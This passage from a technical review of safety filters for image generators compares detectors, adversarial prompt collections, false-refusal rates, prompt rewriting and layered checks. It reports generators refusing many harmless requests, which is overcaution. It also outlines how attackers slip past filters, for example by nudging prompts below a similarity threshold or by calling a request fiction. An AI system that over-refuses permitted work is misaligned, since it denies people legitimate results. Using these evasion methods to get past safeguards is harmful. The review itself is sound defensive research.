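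*PromptSafe* (2025) and *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) give further reasons for caution. *PromptSafe* describes a defence that adjusts its strength according to a toxicity score computed from the prompt's embedding. When the researchers altered the embeddings directly, the scores reversed, so harmful prompts no longer triggered the strong protection. Users can't do quite the same, because they can change only the text and not every embedding corresponds to a possible text. But the test shows that such a score can change sharply over a small distance. When it does, the earlier guarantee, which is based on a limit L to how fast the score changes, becomes too weak to be useful. *Disciplined Diffusion* argues that when a filter compares a prompt with listed concepts by cosine similarity, as Latent Guard does, an attacker needs only to find a version of the prompt just below the threshold, and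 small changes of wording may be enough.

Li and colleagues report no adaptive test of CSTI, and *InGuard* leaves adversarial rewriting of prompts to future work. Evading CSTI should also make it harder for an attacker to get the intended picture, since the early steps that CSTI monitors help to determine the final image. But nobody has measured how much harder, so CSTI's lead over other detectors has been shown only against attackers who didn't know about it.

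### Old attacks on new generators

Most of these tests reuse a few collections of adversarial prompts, many of them optimised for early versions of Stable Diffusion. A string that means something to one encoder may be nonsense to another. Wang and colleagues warn that such collections can lose their effect as generators change, and *InGuard* provides measurements. Alibaba's researchers generated a picture from each prompt with five current generators and had a vision-language model judge the results. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a pornographic picture, in per cent:

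| Collection | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-2512 | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2-klein | InternVL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.2 | 2.7 | 25.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| I2P | 16.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.0 | 44.8 | 60.3 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| RevGen | 64.1 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 30.5 | 47.1 |

Prompts from MMA-Diffusion worked in 1 to 26 per cent of cases and those from Ring-A-Bell in 45 to 60 per cent, so the collections have lost effectiveness at very different rates. RevGen's prompts, which nobody optimised to get past a filter, worked more often than Ring-A-Bell's on four of the five generators.

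Part of the apparent ageing may come from how researchers count successes. Qi and colleagues found that 64.6 per cent of I2P's sexual prompts succeeded on the unprotected Flux.1, while *InGuard*, by researchers at Alibaba, reports 3.2 per cent for FLUX.2-klein, a later generator from the same company. Qi and colleagues used a nudity detector, whereas the Alibaba researchers counted only explicit pictures and treated suggestive ones as safe. I2P's prompts also come from ordinary users, who had not optimised them for a particular encoder, so a low share in the table doesn't necessarily mean they worked much better on older generators.

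A detection rate becomes harder to interpret as a prompt collection ages, because some of the prompts stop producing forbidden pictures. Suppose only 110 of a collection's 1,000 prompts still produce them. A filter that blocks 890 of the 1,000 has a detection rate of 89 per cent, but it may have blocked all 110 working prompts or none of them. To find out, a researcher has to generate the pictures and calculate the detection rate for the working prompts alone.

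This affects the CSTI comparison more than the SafeGuider one. Qi and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where most of the P4D prompts still worked. CSTI caught 92.9 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts on Z-Image, but only 11.2 per cent of that collection produced pornographic pictures on the generator's fast version. If the base version behaves similarly, most of the generations that CSTI stopped would have produced pictures that are safe by *InGuard*'s standard. Li and colleagues want to stop such prompts anyway. Their result is good evidence that a filter can tell what a prompt is about from the drawing network, but weaker evidence that a service should judge the picture.

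### An experiment that could decide

No published comparison includes the strongest candidate for each view. A fair comparison would test four checks on the same current generator: a language model that applies a written policy to the prompt, a classifier on the generator's own embeddings, CSTI, and a recent image classifier. It would also need a fifth check, the same embedding classifier built on a separate language model as large as the generator's encoder. Without this control, the comparison could not show whether the embedding classifier does well because it shares the generator's encoder or because that encoder is large.

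The researchers would need freshly written prompts in separate groups: plain requests, misspellings, look-alike characters, foreign words, descriptions and strings optimised for this generator. They would train the classifiers on some groups and test them on the others, then repeat this with different groups left out. They would also make several pictures from each prompt, have people label them, and score every check by how many forbidden pictures reach the user. About 600 working prompts per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 2 per cent miss rate from a 5 per cent one. They would set all thresholds on one set of harmless prompts and use a second set to test whether the false-refusal rates held.

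For the adaptive test, several teams that know exactly how each check works would attack it with the same computing budget and number of attempts. Repeating the experiment on a generator released a year later would show which checks still worked and how much retraining the others needed.

If the embedding classifier caught more altered prompts than the matching classifier built on the separate language model, the advantage would have to come from sharing the generator's encoder. If both classifiers and the language-model moderator did about equally well, a service could keep its filter separate from the generator and put its effort into a better text model. The case for the image classifier would be strongest if it stayed ahead of the other checks on prompts that mention nothing forbidden, such as "Dutch fields in April from the air", and if the attacking teams got fewer forbidden pictures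 past it than past the others.

Most of this testing could use tulips as the forbidden subject, so that the researchers could publish every prompt and picture for others to check. Commercial moderation services have no category for flowers, so a smaller test with real harms would still be necessary.

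## How many harmless requests are refused

A service can catch more altered prompts by making its filter react to more spellings, synonyms and descriptions, but every addition gives the filter another chance to block something harmless. Suppose that each rule in a filter matches 1 harmless prompt in 10,000, and that the matches are independent. One hundred such rules would block

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 1%

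of harmless prompts. Each rule looks almost free when staff add it, and the total is still a problem, because harmless prompts probably far outnumber unsafe ones.

### A million prompts

Suppose that a service receives a million prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, and that its filter has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-refusal rate of 5 per cent:

| | Received | Blocked | Accepted |
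|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The filter refuses about 53 harmless prompts for every unsafe one it stops. If π is the share of prompts that are unsafe, D the detection rate and F the false-refusal rate, then

share of blocked prompts that are unsafe = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

which is 1.9 per cent here. Better detection hardly helps, since even a perfect D would raise the share only to 2.0 per cent. For half of the blocked prompts to be unsafe, F would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. That is roughly where OpenAI's moderation service stood in the *AEIOU* test, at a setting that caught only 30 per cent of unsafe prompts. A threshold that looks careless in a detection test may look sensible to a company that has to answer the complaints.

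If a service received a million prompts, 1,000 of them unsafe, a stricter setting that raised detection from 95 to 99 per cent and false refusals from 5 to 6 per cent would stop 40 more unsafe prompts and refuse 9,990 more harmless ones. That is about 250 more harmless prompts refused for each additional unsafe one stopped. Many people would accept this to prevent sexual images of children, but not to prevent images that do little or no harm.

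The rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and no current service seems to publish the real one. The nearest figure dates from 2022, when a limited group of trusted users had made over 3 million images with DALL-E 2. OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged less than 0.05 per cent of downloaded or publicly shared images, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those as violations, or fewer than 1.5 per 10,000 images. The rate of unsafe prompts may differ, because the text filter had already stopped some requests and people may not download or share everything they make. If 1.5 in 10,000 prompts were unsafe, the filter in the example would refuse about 350 harmless prompts for each unsafe one it stopped.

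OpenAI's more recent *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its successor for Images 2.5 don't give a false-refusal rate either. Both describe tests on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and both warn that the results don't show how often such prompts arise in real use.

### Realistic prompts and difficult ones

An older document does give one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the generator that followed DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. The company tested its filters on prompts and images, first alone and then together with the chat model, which can refuse a request before it reaches the generator. The table gives the false-refusal rate, in per cent:

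| Source of the test prompts | Filters alone | Filters and chat model |
|---|---|---|
| People hired to get past the safeguards | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Conversations written by a program for the same purpose | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Realistic use | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The same system refused about 20 times as many acceptable requests when the prompts came from testers probing its limits. At the rates for realistic use, the filter in the example of a million prompts would refuse between 4,000 and 7,000 harmless requests instead of 49,950.

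The chat model's refusals also prevented few unsafe results. On the human testers' prompts, they reduced unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent but raised false refusals by 8.5 percentage points. On realistic prompts, unsafe results fell only from 7.1 to 6.8 per cent.

### The OVERT benchmark

Most realistic prompts are easy for a filter to classify, so they are a poor test of how it treats harmless requests that sound dangerous. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 such requests in nine categories, including privacy, copyright, violence and sexual content.

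A language model was given harmless questions that such models tend to refuse, and it turned them into requests for pictures. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his driving record. The original questions on violence and discrimination were too mild to provoke refusals, so the model wrote new prompts for these two categories from instructions and examples.

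The same model then removed prompts that it judged harmful. People checked a sample of 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92 per cent of its "harmless" labels in every category. After deleting near-duplicates, the researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, and kept only those it refused often enough. The collection therefore contains only prompts that at least one model has refused, so a refusal rate on it does not measure how often ordinary users are refused.

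Cheng and colleagues tested four generators on 1,800 of these prompts, with DALL-E 3 in two forms. They also had the language model rewrite the prompts into 1,785 truly harmful ones. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the service refused or if its picture turned out harmless. The figures are percentages:

| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
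|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5 | 57.2 | 67.4 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 54.6 | 62.2 |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 | 82.5 |

Some of the refusals in the first column may have been correct. Stable Diffusion refused almost nothing, and three vision-language models, by majority vote, classified its pictures as harmful for 10.8 per cent of the "harmless" prompts.

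The results don't favour either text or image checks in general. Stable Diffusion and FLUX1.1 Pro both relied on a check of the finished picture, yet they are near opposite ends of the table. FLUX1.1 Pro, which the researchers ran at its strictest setting, refused 86.5 per cent of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3.0 per cent of those about copyright. Cheng and colleagues attribute the better balance of DALL-E 3's programming interface to its language-model text filter, but that service also checked its images, and the test can't separate the effects of the two checks.

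### What a correlation of 0.898 means

Cheng and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal. This measure ranks the cases on each quantity and compares the ranks. If d is the difference between a case's two ranks and there are n cases without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the five services in the table, ranked by harmless prompts refused and by safe responses, the differences in rank are 0, −2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

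The published figure is probably higher because it includes separate points for each group of harms. If so, it partly reflects differences between topics. Services refuse more requests about sexual content, harmless or not, than about copyright, which produces a correlation even if no service is stricter than another overall. The value of 0.7 comes from only five services, too few to establish a general rule.

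### Newer services

Most of the tested generators now have successors. Meow Apps (2026), a blog that compares image models, lists OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 as current in December 2026. IMG.LY's *Benchmark prompts* includes FLUX.2.

Newer measurements use different prompts from OVERT, so they can't show directly whether over-refusal has fallen since then. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For prompts about race, Nano Banana 2's figure was 44.0 per cent. Some prompts in such a test invite a stereotype, so a refusal can be reasonable, but Nano Banana 2 also refused every attempt at some neutral prompts, such as "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook."

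Zhu and colleagues tested the same two models on requests for forged records and other images that can do harm when used. Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99 per cent of these and GPT Image 2 refused 5.38 per cent, the highest rate among eleven generators. Nano Banana 2 thus refused a much larger share of requests about race, some of them neutral, than of requests for harmful documents. It seems to react to certain topics rather than being cautious in general.

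In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of tools for interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused a harmless request to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. The testers got some refused tasks through on this and other models by trying again or explaining that the content was fictional.

### Near-unsafe prompts and seven detectors

Whole services differ in their policies as well as their filters. Li and colleagues used OVERT to compare individual detectors, including their own, CSTI. They set aside 200 of the 1,800 prompts to adapt the detectors that could be trained and tested all seven on the other 1,600. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each one blocked, in per cent:

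| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| GuardT2I | 32.5 | 26.1 |
| Wukong | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| Latent Guard | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| IGD | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| DAG | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| CSTI | 5.3 | 8.3 |

The text classifier and GuardT2I had also blocked many everyday captions in Qi and colleagues' comparison, so their problem isn't limited to alarming words.

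CSTI's low refusal rates need some qualification. Its detectors cover nudity and violence, while OVERT also includes privacy, copyright and discrimination. A nudity detector is unlikely to block a picture of James Bond's driving record, so a low rate on such prompts is unremarkable, but the text classifier did badly even though it also targets sexual and violent content. The 200 practice prompts also came from the same collection as the test. A service would need its own examples of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and CSTI might do worse without them.

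### A law or a defect

With a single scoring method, a stricter setting that blocks more harmful prompts inevitably refuses more harmless ones too. DALL-E 3 may be an example. The ChatGPT version refused more harmful and harmless prompts than the API version, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that both used the same filters but ChatGPT applied a stricter policy.

One method can catch more harmful prompts than another without refusing more harmless ones. DALL-E 3's programming interface refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro, and fewer harmless ones. Among the seven detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, those with higher average detection rates in the main CSTI comparison tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts on OVERT (rank correlation −0.82). The detector with the highest detection rate blocked the fewest harmless prompts, and the one with the lowest blocked the most. The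 detection rates were measured with each detector's threshold set to give 5 per cent false refusals on easier prompts, so they reflect how well each method separates harmful from harmless prompts, not how strict its setting is. Better separation appears to reduce both missed harmful prompts and false refusals.

In OVERT's illegal activities category, two image generators also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. A trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones cannot explain this, since even random refusals would affect both groups about equally. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 per cent of the harmless prompts and 67 per cent of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 and 58.4 per cent respectively.

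There is a real mathematical limit, but it demands less than the word "trade-off" suggests. In *SPOT* (2026), Lee, Yoon and Kang compare a protected generator with the original. Let u be the probability that the original draws an unsafe picture from a given prompt, and u′ the probability with the protection in place. Total variation, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of pictures. Then

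u′ ≥ u − TV

The proof is short when every picture is either safe or unsafe. The unsafe pictures form one set, so the difference in their probability, u − u′, can't exceed the largest such difference over all sets of pictures. If a prompt produces a tulip 90 per cent of the time and the service wants at most 5 per cent, the probabilities have to shift by at least 85 percentage points. If the prompt produces a tulip only 2 per cent of the time, nothing has to change. Safety therefore requires changing the output of risky prompts, but the theorem gives no reason to interfere with harmless ones.

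Lee and colleagues compared several existing methods and found that those with the largest safety gains also tended to change the pictures from harmless captions most. But this was only a tendency among the methods they tested, and their own method did well on both measures.

Better filters can't remove every error. If two people type the same request for a certificate, one for a play and one for a fraud, a filter that receives only the text can't distinguish them. If 95 of 100 such requests are harmless, the service can either refuse those 95 along with the 5 harmful ones or allow all 100. Only further information, such as the user's history, could separate them.

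The number of false refusals also depends on what the service forbids. OpenAI tried to stop DALL-E from drawing any public figure, but when it launched the GPT-4o generator it allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by the head of model behaviour at OpenAI, describes the change as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas". The change made harmless portraits of a president acceptable without any improvement in a classifier.

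### Rewriting the prompt instead

A service can also change a doubtful prompt and draw the new version, as SafeGuider does by deleting tokens. Cheng and colleagues tested whether rewriting could rescue OVERT's harmless prompts. A language model rephrased prompts in two categories to avoid a refusal, and people judged whether the meaning had survived. It had in 66.2 per cent of prompts about sexual content and 44.0 per cent of those about illegal activities. The table shows how refusal rates changed, in per cent:

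| Service | Sexual content: before | After | Illegal activities: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 36.5 | 7.0 | 74.0 | 3.0 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0 | 41.9 | 72.5 | 46.0 |

Rewriting every prompt about illegal activities cut Imagen 3's refusal rate from 48 to 2 per cent, but it would have left fewer users with the picture they wanted. Imagen 3 accepted 52 per cent of the original prompts, while at most 44 per cent can have passed after rewriting with their meaning intact. A service should therefore rewrite only the prompts that it would otherwise refuse.

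The rewriter either added a harmless context, such as education, which usually preserved the meaning, or replaced sensitive words with vaguer ones, which often did not. If tulips were forbidden, "a tulip chair in a waiting room" could safely become "a tulip chair, a piece of furniture, in a waiting room". Changing it to "a chair in a waiting room" would lose the design the user asked for. The experiment covered only harmless prompts, so it did not test whether the added context would also help harmful ones get past a filter.

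Lee and colleagues designed SPOT to change as little as possible. A language model proposes several rewrites c′ of the prompt c and estimates the risk r of each. The program then chooses the version with the lowest value of

d(c, c′) + α × max(r(c′) − τ, 0)

where d is the angle between the embeddings of the two texts, τ is the highest risk the service allows and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The original prompt is always among the candidates. Suppose that τ = 0.1 and α = 2:

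| Candidate | Distance | Estimated risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red tulip in the rain (original) | 0 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| a red rose in the rain | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| a red umbrella in the rain | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

SPOT leaves a harmless request unchanged, provided that the language model estimates its risk correctly. The original prompt has no distance from itself and no penalty, so its total is 0 and no rewrite can have a lower one. If the model mistook a tulip chair for a prohibited flower, the user would get a different chair.

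The program can repeat the search from the chosen version. It then generates a picture, and a vision-language model checks the picture against the same limit τ. If the picture fails, the process restarts, up to a fixed number of attempts.

SPOT left 97.7 per cent of 3,000 COCO captions unchanged. Three other rewriting systems, VALOR, IPR and POSI, left 92.4, 54.9 and 25.9 per cent unchanged. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 36 to 6 per cent on I2P and from 52 to 4 per cent on Unsafe Diffusion. COCO captions are an easy test because they describe everyday scenes. Prompts like OVERT's would better show whether SPOT leaves harmless requests alone when they sound dangerous. Changing 2.3 per cent of prompts would still affect about 23,000 in the example of a million, although a small change inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

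OpenAI builds a similar step into the generator. In its "thinking" mode, Images 2.0 reasons about a request before drawing, and the company trained it to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures. On prompts designed to produce violations, 6.7 per cent of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.2 and 99.1 per cent. The filters caught forbidden pictures in about 6 per cent of attempts in thinking mode and 21 per cent in ordinary mode, so thinking mode more often returned a picture instead of an error message. OpenAI doesn't report how closely those pictures matched the requests, or how often the model altered a harmless one.

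A rewriting system cannot preserve a request whose whole point is the forbidden subject, a conflict that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asked for a tulip, for example, may not want a rose. SPOT also ran out of attempts on 3.6 per cent of prompts. In those cases it returns the last picture, which failed the check, so a service with strict rules would have to refuse the requests.

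## Whether several checks cover one another's gaps

SPOT pairs a language model that rewrites the prompt with another model that checks the image, and commercial services combine more checks than that. If each check catches what the others miss, a service might be able to run a better text filter, a filter on the generator's embeddings and a check on the image together instead of choosing among them.

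### When a second check helps

Let m₁ be the share of unsafe requests that one check misses, and c the share of those missed requests that a second check misses too. Then

share that gets through = m₁ × c

The separate miss rates of two checks can't tell us how well they work together, because that depends on how often they miss the same requests. Suppose a service forbids tulips and receives 100 requests for them. Its text filter misses 20, and its image check, used alone, would miss 10. If the errors are independent, the image check misses a tenth of the text filter's 20, and 2 tulips get through. If all 10 of the image check's misses are among those 20, 10 tulips get through, and the text filter adds nothing to the image check. If the two checks never miss the same request, no tulips get through.

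Whether one check catches what another misses depends on why the first one fails. A text filter that doesn't handle German may miss "Tulpe", but the prompt's language doesn't affect an image classifier. One check can't make up for the other when both fail for the same reason. If the service's policy covers tulip flowers but not bulbs, both checks will probably accept a picture of a bulb.

Some requests are also harder than others for every check. If two checks catch all of the easier half of requests, and each independently misses 40 per cent of the harder half, then each misses 20 per cent overall. Multiplying those overall rates gives an estimate of 4 per cent getting past both checks, but the true figure is 8 per cent. Adaptive attackers increase the overlap further, because they look for prompts that every check misses.

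### What OpenAI combines

By 2023, DALL·E 3 had several checks: refusals by ChatGPT, text classifiers, blocklists, automatic rewriting of prompts and classifiers for the finished image. OpenAI (2025) describes DALL·E 3's 2025 successor, GPT-4o's image generator, as part of the chat model and says it produces an image piece by piece instead of removing noise from it. Checks designed to run on noisy latents during generation, such as CSTI, would need redesigning for this kind of generator. In OpenAI's tests, adding refusals by the chat model prevented few unsafe results but blocked many more acceptable requests.

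For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that analyzes an uploaded picture and the prompt together. When editing an image, someone might upload a photograph of a tulip and write "put this in her hand". A filter that receives only the text has nothing to match, because the prompt doesn't mention a flower.

### Separate results for the prompt and the image

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains something rare: results for two layers on the same pictures. The company generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged each picture ten times to decide whether it did. OpenAI then measured whether the prompt check, the image check or both would have stopped each forbidden picture. The published totals imply this breakdown:

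| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Caught by the image check alone | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed by both if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

In ordinary mode, the image check missed 12.7 per cent of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8 per cent. If the two checks' errors were independent, about 20 forbidden pictures would have passed both, but 27 did. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in twenty tests. The checks thus fail for mostly different reasons. Without the image check, 129 more forbidden pictures would have got through, compared with 60 more without the prompt check.

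The results for thinking mode are less encouraging. The model drew far fewer forbidden pictures, but the share of all pictures that broke the rules and escaped both checks barely fell, from 0.87 per cent in ordinary mode to 0.84 per cent. It would have fallen to 0.26 per cent if the checks had still missed only 3.9 per cent of forbidden pictures. The model had probably made the obvious requests safe, leaving subtler pictures that were also harder for the checks to recognise. The model's caution therefore overlapped heavily with the two checks, even though the checks hardly overlapped with each other.

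These figures may understate the overlap. If the grader and the image check miss the same kinds of harmful picture, the table leaves those pictures out.

The card for Images 2.5 breaks results down by topic but not by layer. OpenAI reports that forbidden pictures reached the user for 1.09 per cent of adversarial prompts with the main model and 1.41 per cent with a second version, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, though the differences weren't statistically significant. With the main model, the checks blocked 89.1 per cent of prompts about sexual content and let forbidden pictures through for 0.52 per cent. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2 per cent and let forbidden pictures through for 2.86 per cent. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, the checks stopped more than 99 per cent of such pictures for sexual content but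 only about 78 per cent for wrongdoing.

### Two weak filters in a row

Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, measured a text filter and an image filter on five openly available generators. Their control prompts describe things that people anywhere would recognise as harmful, such as violence or fraud. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that passed each filter. The column for independent errors multiplies the two rates:

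| Generator | Text filter | Image filter | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| SDXL 0.9 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.1 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 92.1 | 91.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 92.1 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |

On four generators, slightly more prompts passed both filters than would be expected if the filters missed prompts independently, and on one generator slightly fewer did. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 140 prompts, in which the difference for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is fewer than two prompts. This is too little data to show that the filters tend to miss the same prompts.

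The low catch rate of each filter is a bigger problem here than overlap. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the text filter stopped about 8 per cent of the prompts and the image filter about 4 per cent, so together they could have stopped at most about 12 per cent, even with no overlap. The rates may be low partly because the filters don't match the test. Stable Diffusion's original safety checker, for example, covers only sexual content, while most of the controls concern other harms.

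### Symbols that neither filter recognises

The benchmark mainly covers pictures that look ordinary to most people but are insulting, hateful or threatening within one culture. In parts of East Asia, for instance, a certain colour of ink marks the name of a dead person, so writing a living person's name in that colour can be an insult. Nothing in the prompt is misspelt or encoded, and the picture shows exactly what the user asked for.

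Jang and colleagues compiled a list of such symbols and practices from sources including catalogues of extremist emblems, court cases and lists of censored terms. Each entry needed at least two independent sources and the approval of two student researchers, at least one a native speaker from the region. A language model then wrote everyday scenes containing the symbol and, in a separate step, checked that each scene would seem harmless to outsiders. At least one native speaker reviewed every prompt that the researchers kept. The final set has 10,709 prompts for six regions, plus 2,648 controls.

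On a sample of these prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 98.9 per cent passed the text filter, 98.9 per cent passed the image filter and 97.8 per cent passed both, which is the rate expected if the filters' errors were independent. Together, the two filters stopped only 2.2 per cent of the prompts.

Checking the image can fail when an ordinary object has a harmful meaning that the classifier wasn't trained on. Suppose that in one country the tulip had become the emblem of a group that carried out a massacre. An image classifier could recognise the flower perfectly and still let the image through. A spelling corrector wouldn't help either. An embedding filter might do better if the text encoder had learned the association from its training data, but only if the filter's developers had also labelled such prompts as unsafe. If none of the checks was trained on the meaning, adding another of the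 same kind won't close the gap.

Newer filters block more than these results suggest. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, blocked 54.4 per cent of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5 per cent of the controls. Its lowest rate was 37.1 per cent, for religious offences. But the benchmark contains no harmless prompts, so these figures don't show whether Llama Guard recognised the symbols or just blocks many prompts of every kind.

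A service that works in many countries also has to decide where a rule applies. If it blocked tulips everywhere because of their meaning in one country, it would refuse gardeners and florists in other countries. A language model given notes on the user's region could in principle apply the rule only where it is relevant, though people send pictures across borders.

### How far to trust the simulated judges

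Jang and colleagues tested that idea with simulated judges. In the main test, all the judges were the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B. Six had instructions to act as a cultural anthropologist from one of the regions and a short paragraph about its history, norms and symbols. A seventh received no cultural background. Each judge scored how strongly a scene represented a named kind of harm, from 0 to 10.

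The judge from the relevant region gave the culture-specific prompts an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the judge without a background. The scores were almost equal on the controls, so the regional judges weren't simply harsher.

A further test separated the effect of cultural knowledge from that of role-play. The East Asian judge gave its own region's prompts an average score of 7.67. When the researchers kept its identity but replaced its notes with those for Europe, the average fell to 7.16, below the 7.45 from the judge without any cultural background. The wrong notes apparently made the judge look for symbols that weren't there. Seven of eight other language models also gave higher scores with the right regional background, while the smallest Qwen model showed almost no effect.

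The size of the effect is less reliable than its direction. In a small trial, the researchers told all the judges to consider coded meanings and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The regional judges' advantage then disappeared (−0.10). Some regional notes also named symbols that appear in the test. Removing every prompt that might have benefited from this, about a third of the total, reduced the gap from 0.82 to 0.63.

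The judge without a background also recognized much of the culture-specific harm. Its average score was 6.92 for the culture-specific prompts and 6.65 for the openly harmful controls. It probably helped that the question named the type of harm to look for, which an ordinary filter isn't told.

Volunteers from the regions confirmed that the prompts were harmful, which supports the selection of examples. But there were only 26 volunteers, and two of them covered South America's 1,893 prompts. The volunteers' decisions to keep or reject prompts also can't be used to tell whether a score of 7.74 is better than 6.92. The simulated judges' results are good evidence that regional knowledge changes a model's decisions, but a service would need people from each region and many harmless pictures to find out whether the new decisions are right.

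### Three layers inside the generator

The system in *InGuard* (September 2026) places three layers inside the generator to check for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob.

The embedding classifier from the earlier comparison with text filters averages the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens, grades pornography and gore from 0 to 5, and identifies any forbidden character. The system blocks the most severe prompts, sends doubtful ones to the next layer and leaves the rest unchanged. At this stage, it never refuses a prompt for a forbidden character alone.

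**Softening the embeddings.** For a doubtful prompt, the program estimates which tokens carry the forbidden meaning. It replaces each token in turn, encodes the prompt again and measures d, the length of the part of the new embedding that lies outside the directions of the forbidden concepts. If replacing "tulip" takes the tulip meaning away, d will be unusually large for that token. The program compares each token's d with the average for the others:

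r = d / average d of the other tokens

It then calculates how much of the token's embedding to change:

γ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − 1 − α)/τ))

new embedding = (1 − γ) × original + γ × cleaned

The cleaned version has the forbidden directions removed. α moves the threshold, and τ sets how gradually the change sets in. Suppose d is 1.2 for "tulip" in "a red tulip in the rain" and 1.0 for each of the other five words. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.05, "tulip" has r = 1.2 and γ = 0.95, so the program replaces almost all of its embedding. "Red" has r = 0.96 and γ = 0.15, so most of its embedding stays the same. An earlier method, SAFREE, uses an all-or-nothing rule that leaves a token unchanged even if it is just below the threshold.

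InGuard's softening made 29.9 to 67.6 per cent of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, compared with 21.4 to 58.2 per cent for SAFREE. About a third or more of these pictures stayed unsafe on every generator, so InGuard needs another check.

**Checking the forming image.** The generators in this test learn to move from noise to a finished latent along a straight line. At time t, with 0 for pure noise and 1 for the finished latent, the program can estimate the end of the line:

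estimate = current value + (1 − t) × predicted speed

If a number in the latent starts at 0.2 and should end at 0.8, its speed is 0.6. At t = 0.4 it has reached 0.44, and adding the speed times the remaining time gives an estimate of 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.80. Real predictions are less exact, but a classifier that used these estimates after 44 to 50 per cent of the steps had an average F1 score within 2 points of that of a classifier for finished images. This layer checks every picture, including those from prompts that the first layer classified as harmless.

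### InGuard against a conventional pair

The Alibaba researchers compared InGuard with a text classifier followed by a classifier for finished images. Their safety rate is the share of requests that end in a safe picture or no picture. Disturbance is the share of harmless requests that a system blocks or whose picture it changes so much that it no longer fits the prompt. All figures are percentages:

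| Generator | Safe, no checks | Safe, conventional | Safe, InGuard | Disturbed, conventional | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 10.6 | 4.5 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7 | 97.0 | 98.6 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| InternVL-U | 48.2 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

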